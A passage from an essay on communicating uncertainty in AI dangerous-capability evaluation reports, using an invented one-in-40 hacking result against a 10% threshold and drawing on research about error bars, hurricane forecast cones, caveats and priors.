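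These scores describe three reports from spring 2025, all published before STREAM existed. The reviewers, who had helped write the standard, accepted that reasonable people could score some items differently. They also thought reports were becoming more detailed. The three companies were among the most open at the time. In a wider comparison from that July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that one company had published no quantitative results.

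Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want the major machine-learning conference to require papers to list every safety claim they make, with the evidence needed to check it. If that evidence is too sensitive even for confidential review, researchers could still mention the result but could not use it to conclude that a model is "below threshold". For the invented result, they would report "1 of 40" without a verdict. I think this limit is sensible because outsiders most need to check the verdict.

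### Drawing the chart

A chart of the invented result needs a dot at 2.5%, a vertical line from 0.1% to 11% for the interval, and a horizontal line at 10% labelled "safeguards required". The axis should start at zero and extend past both the interval and the threshold.

Many evaluators would instead draw a solid bar from zero to 2.5% with an error bar on top. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) showed 96 people forecasts of elections, snowfall and investment returns, each with a margin of error and a red dot marking a possible outcome, and asked how likely that outcome was. With bar charts, people thought a dot inside the bar was more likely than a dot the same distance above the bar's top. Correll and Gleicher found no significant bias with designs that look the same above and below the estimate. The 10% threshold is above the top of the bar, so a bar chart would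 probably make a crossing look less likely than it is.

"Error Bars Considered Harmful" recommends two alternatives. A gradient plot is solid across the 95% interval and fades out beyond it, while a violin plot is widest at the most probable values. For the invented result, a gradient plot would shade 10% as darkly as 2.5%. A violin plot would give a better picture because it would be narrow at 10%, but the evaluators would have to choose a prior to draw it.

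The chart itself also has to show the interval. In another experiment, with 48 people, Correll and Gleicher compared bar charts that had error bars with bar charts that gave the margin of error only in the text underneath. With error bars, 91.6% of answers followed the estimate, as the data warranted, compared with 62.2% without them. But people were more confident without error bars (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9).

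The dot for the estimate should be small. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) found that adding the mean to uncertainty displays biased people's estimates and decisions slightly, but readers of an evaluation still need to see the estimate.

An interval around an average can also mislead people about individual outcomes. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, asked people to imagine a contest to slide a boulder farther than an opponent. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied by about 30 metres either way, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

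Some people saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, which were narrow because each average came from 1,000 slides. On average, they thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover individual slides, and their average answer was 67%. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues) found in three experiments that even experts confuse uncertainty about an average with variation among individual outcomes.

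In the hacking test, the interval from 0.1% to 11% covers the model's average success rate over the pool, not what an attacker who can retry would achieve. Evaluators who think attackers will retry should add a second panel showing the chance of at least one success.

The boulder experiment applies more directly to charts that compare people working with and without a model. A large trial can produce narrow intervals around the two averages, which makes a small uplift look as if it would help nearly everyone. When Hofman and colleagues kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of individual slides, people offered 70 "Ice Dollars" for the special boulder instead of 88. With prediction intervals they offered 52, still well above the 17.5 the advantage was worth.

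Readers may also assume that the danger stops where an interval ends. The US National Hurricane Center's forecast cone shows the probable path of a storm's centre, but the centre leaves the cone about a third of the time, and damage can occur well outside the cone. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,847 Florida residents and found that almost half wrongly believed that areas outside the cone were safe.

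On a threshold chart, the same mistake would be to treat any rate above the error bar as impossible, even if weak tools had held the score down. Evaluators could add a fainter line above the interval to show the effect of better tools. For the invented result, this line would extend to about 23% if they think better tools might double the success rate. They would have to label the line as a judgement because it has no confidence level.

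In 2024 the hurricane centre introduced an experimental cone that also colours inland areas under a storm watch or warning. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* reports that people found those areas more easily with the new cone but did not change their view of the risk. A clearer threshold chart might likewise help people read the result without making them more or less worried.

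A chart can also show many possible outcomes instead of a summary. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested animated charts in which each frame shows one random draw. People answered questions about two or three quantities much more accurately with these than with error bars, but did about equally well on most questions about a single quantity. Animation might therefore help evaluators compare several models, while a dot and a line are probably enough for comparing one model with a fixed threshold.

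None of these experiments involved people deciding whether to release an AI model, and no published experiment seems to have tested wordings like the three summaries above on such people. The advice here is therefore extrapolated from experiments about boulders, elections and storms. A developer or regulator could easily test it by showing different versions of a summary to its own staff.

### Caveats that nobody reads

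Most readers may not get through eight statements, and caveats tend to get lost when other people copy a result. For example, the hurricane centre prints a note on its cone that hazardous conditions can occur outside it, but television stations often remove the note, according to the news article *How Hurricane Ian's “cone” of predicted path confused some Floridians*.

Labels have a similar problem. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses OpenAI's report on how persuasive GPT-4o was. OpenAI rated the model "Medium", although its text only "marginally" crossed that threshold and its voice stayed in the low-risk band. Samadi argues that the category may reach more readers than the qualification.

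Extra text helps a little. When Hofman and colleagues gave everyone captions that explained both kinds of interval, the gap between what the two groups would pay for the special boulder shrank from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. So evaluators should keep the caveats but not rely on them. "Does not rule out 10%" belongs in the first two sentences of the summary and on the chart next to the threshold line, where it is harder to crop out. The full table can go further down for regulators and other specialists.

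Evaluators can also cut caveats that apply to every test, such as a reminder that the science of evaluation is young. A caveat is worth including if readers can learn from it which way the result might be wrong and roughly by how much.

### Probabilities that look too exact

Readers will often want to know the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, one success in 40 gives a 7% chance that the true rate is above 10%. That figure looks like a measurement, but much of it comes from the prior, which is an argument against publishing it.

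The objection has some merit. If an evaluator also counts 20 failed attempts by a similar model as equally good evidence, the chance falls to about 1%. If the similar model had instead succeeded twice in ten attempts, the chance would be 24%.

Research on how people react to precise figures is mixed. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment in which people found a narrow estimate more believable than a wider one that contained it. But when asked which estimate they were more sceptical about, people also chose the narrow one. In weather and climate forecasts, people trusted single figures less than ranges.

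If evaluators left the probability out, each reader would still apply a prior without noticing. Evaluators can round the figure, name the assumption behind it, and show how much it changes under other reasonable assumptions. For the invented result, they could write "about 7% if we had no prior view, and between 1% and 24% depending on how much weight we give to similar models". If the developer's cut-off for adding safeguards is a 2% chance, the 1% figure is below it and the other two are above it, so evaluators should also state which prior the developer used for its decision.
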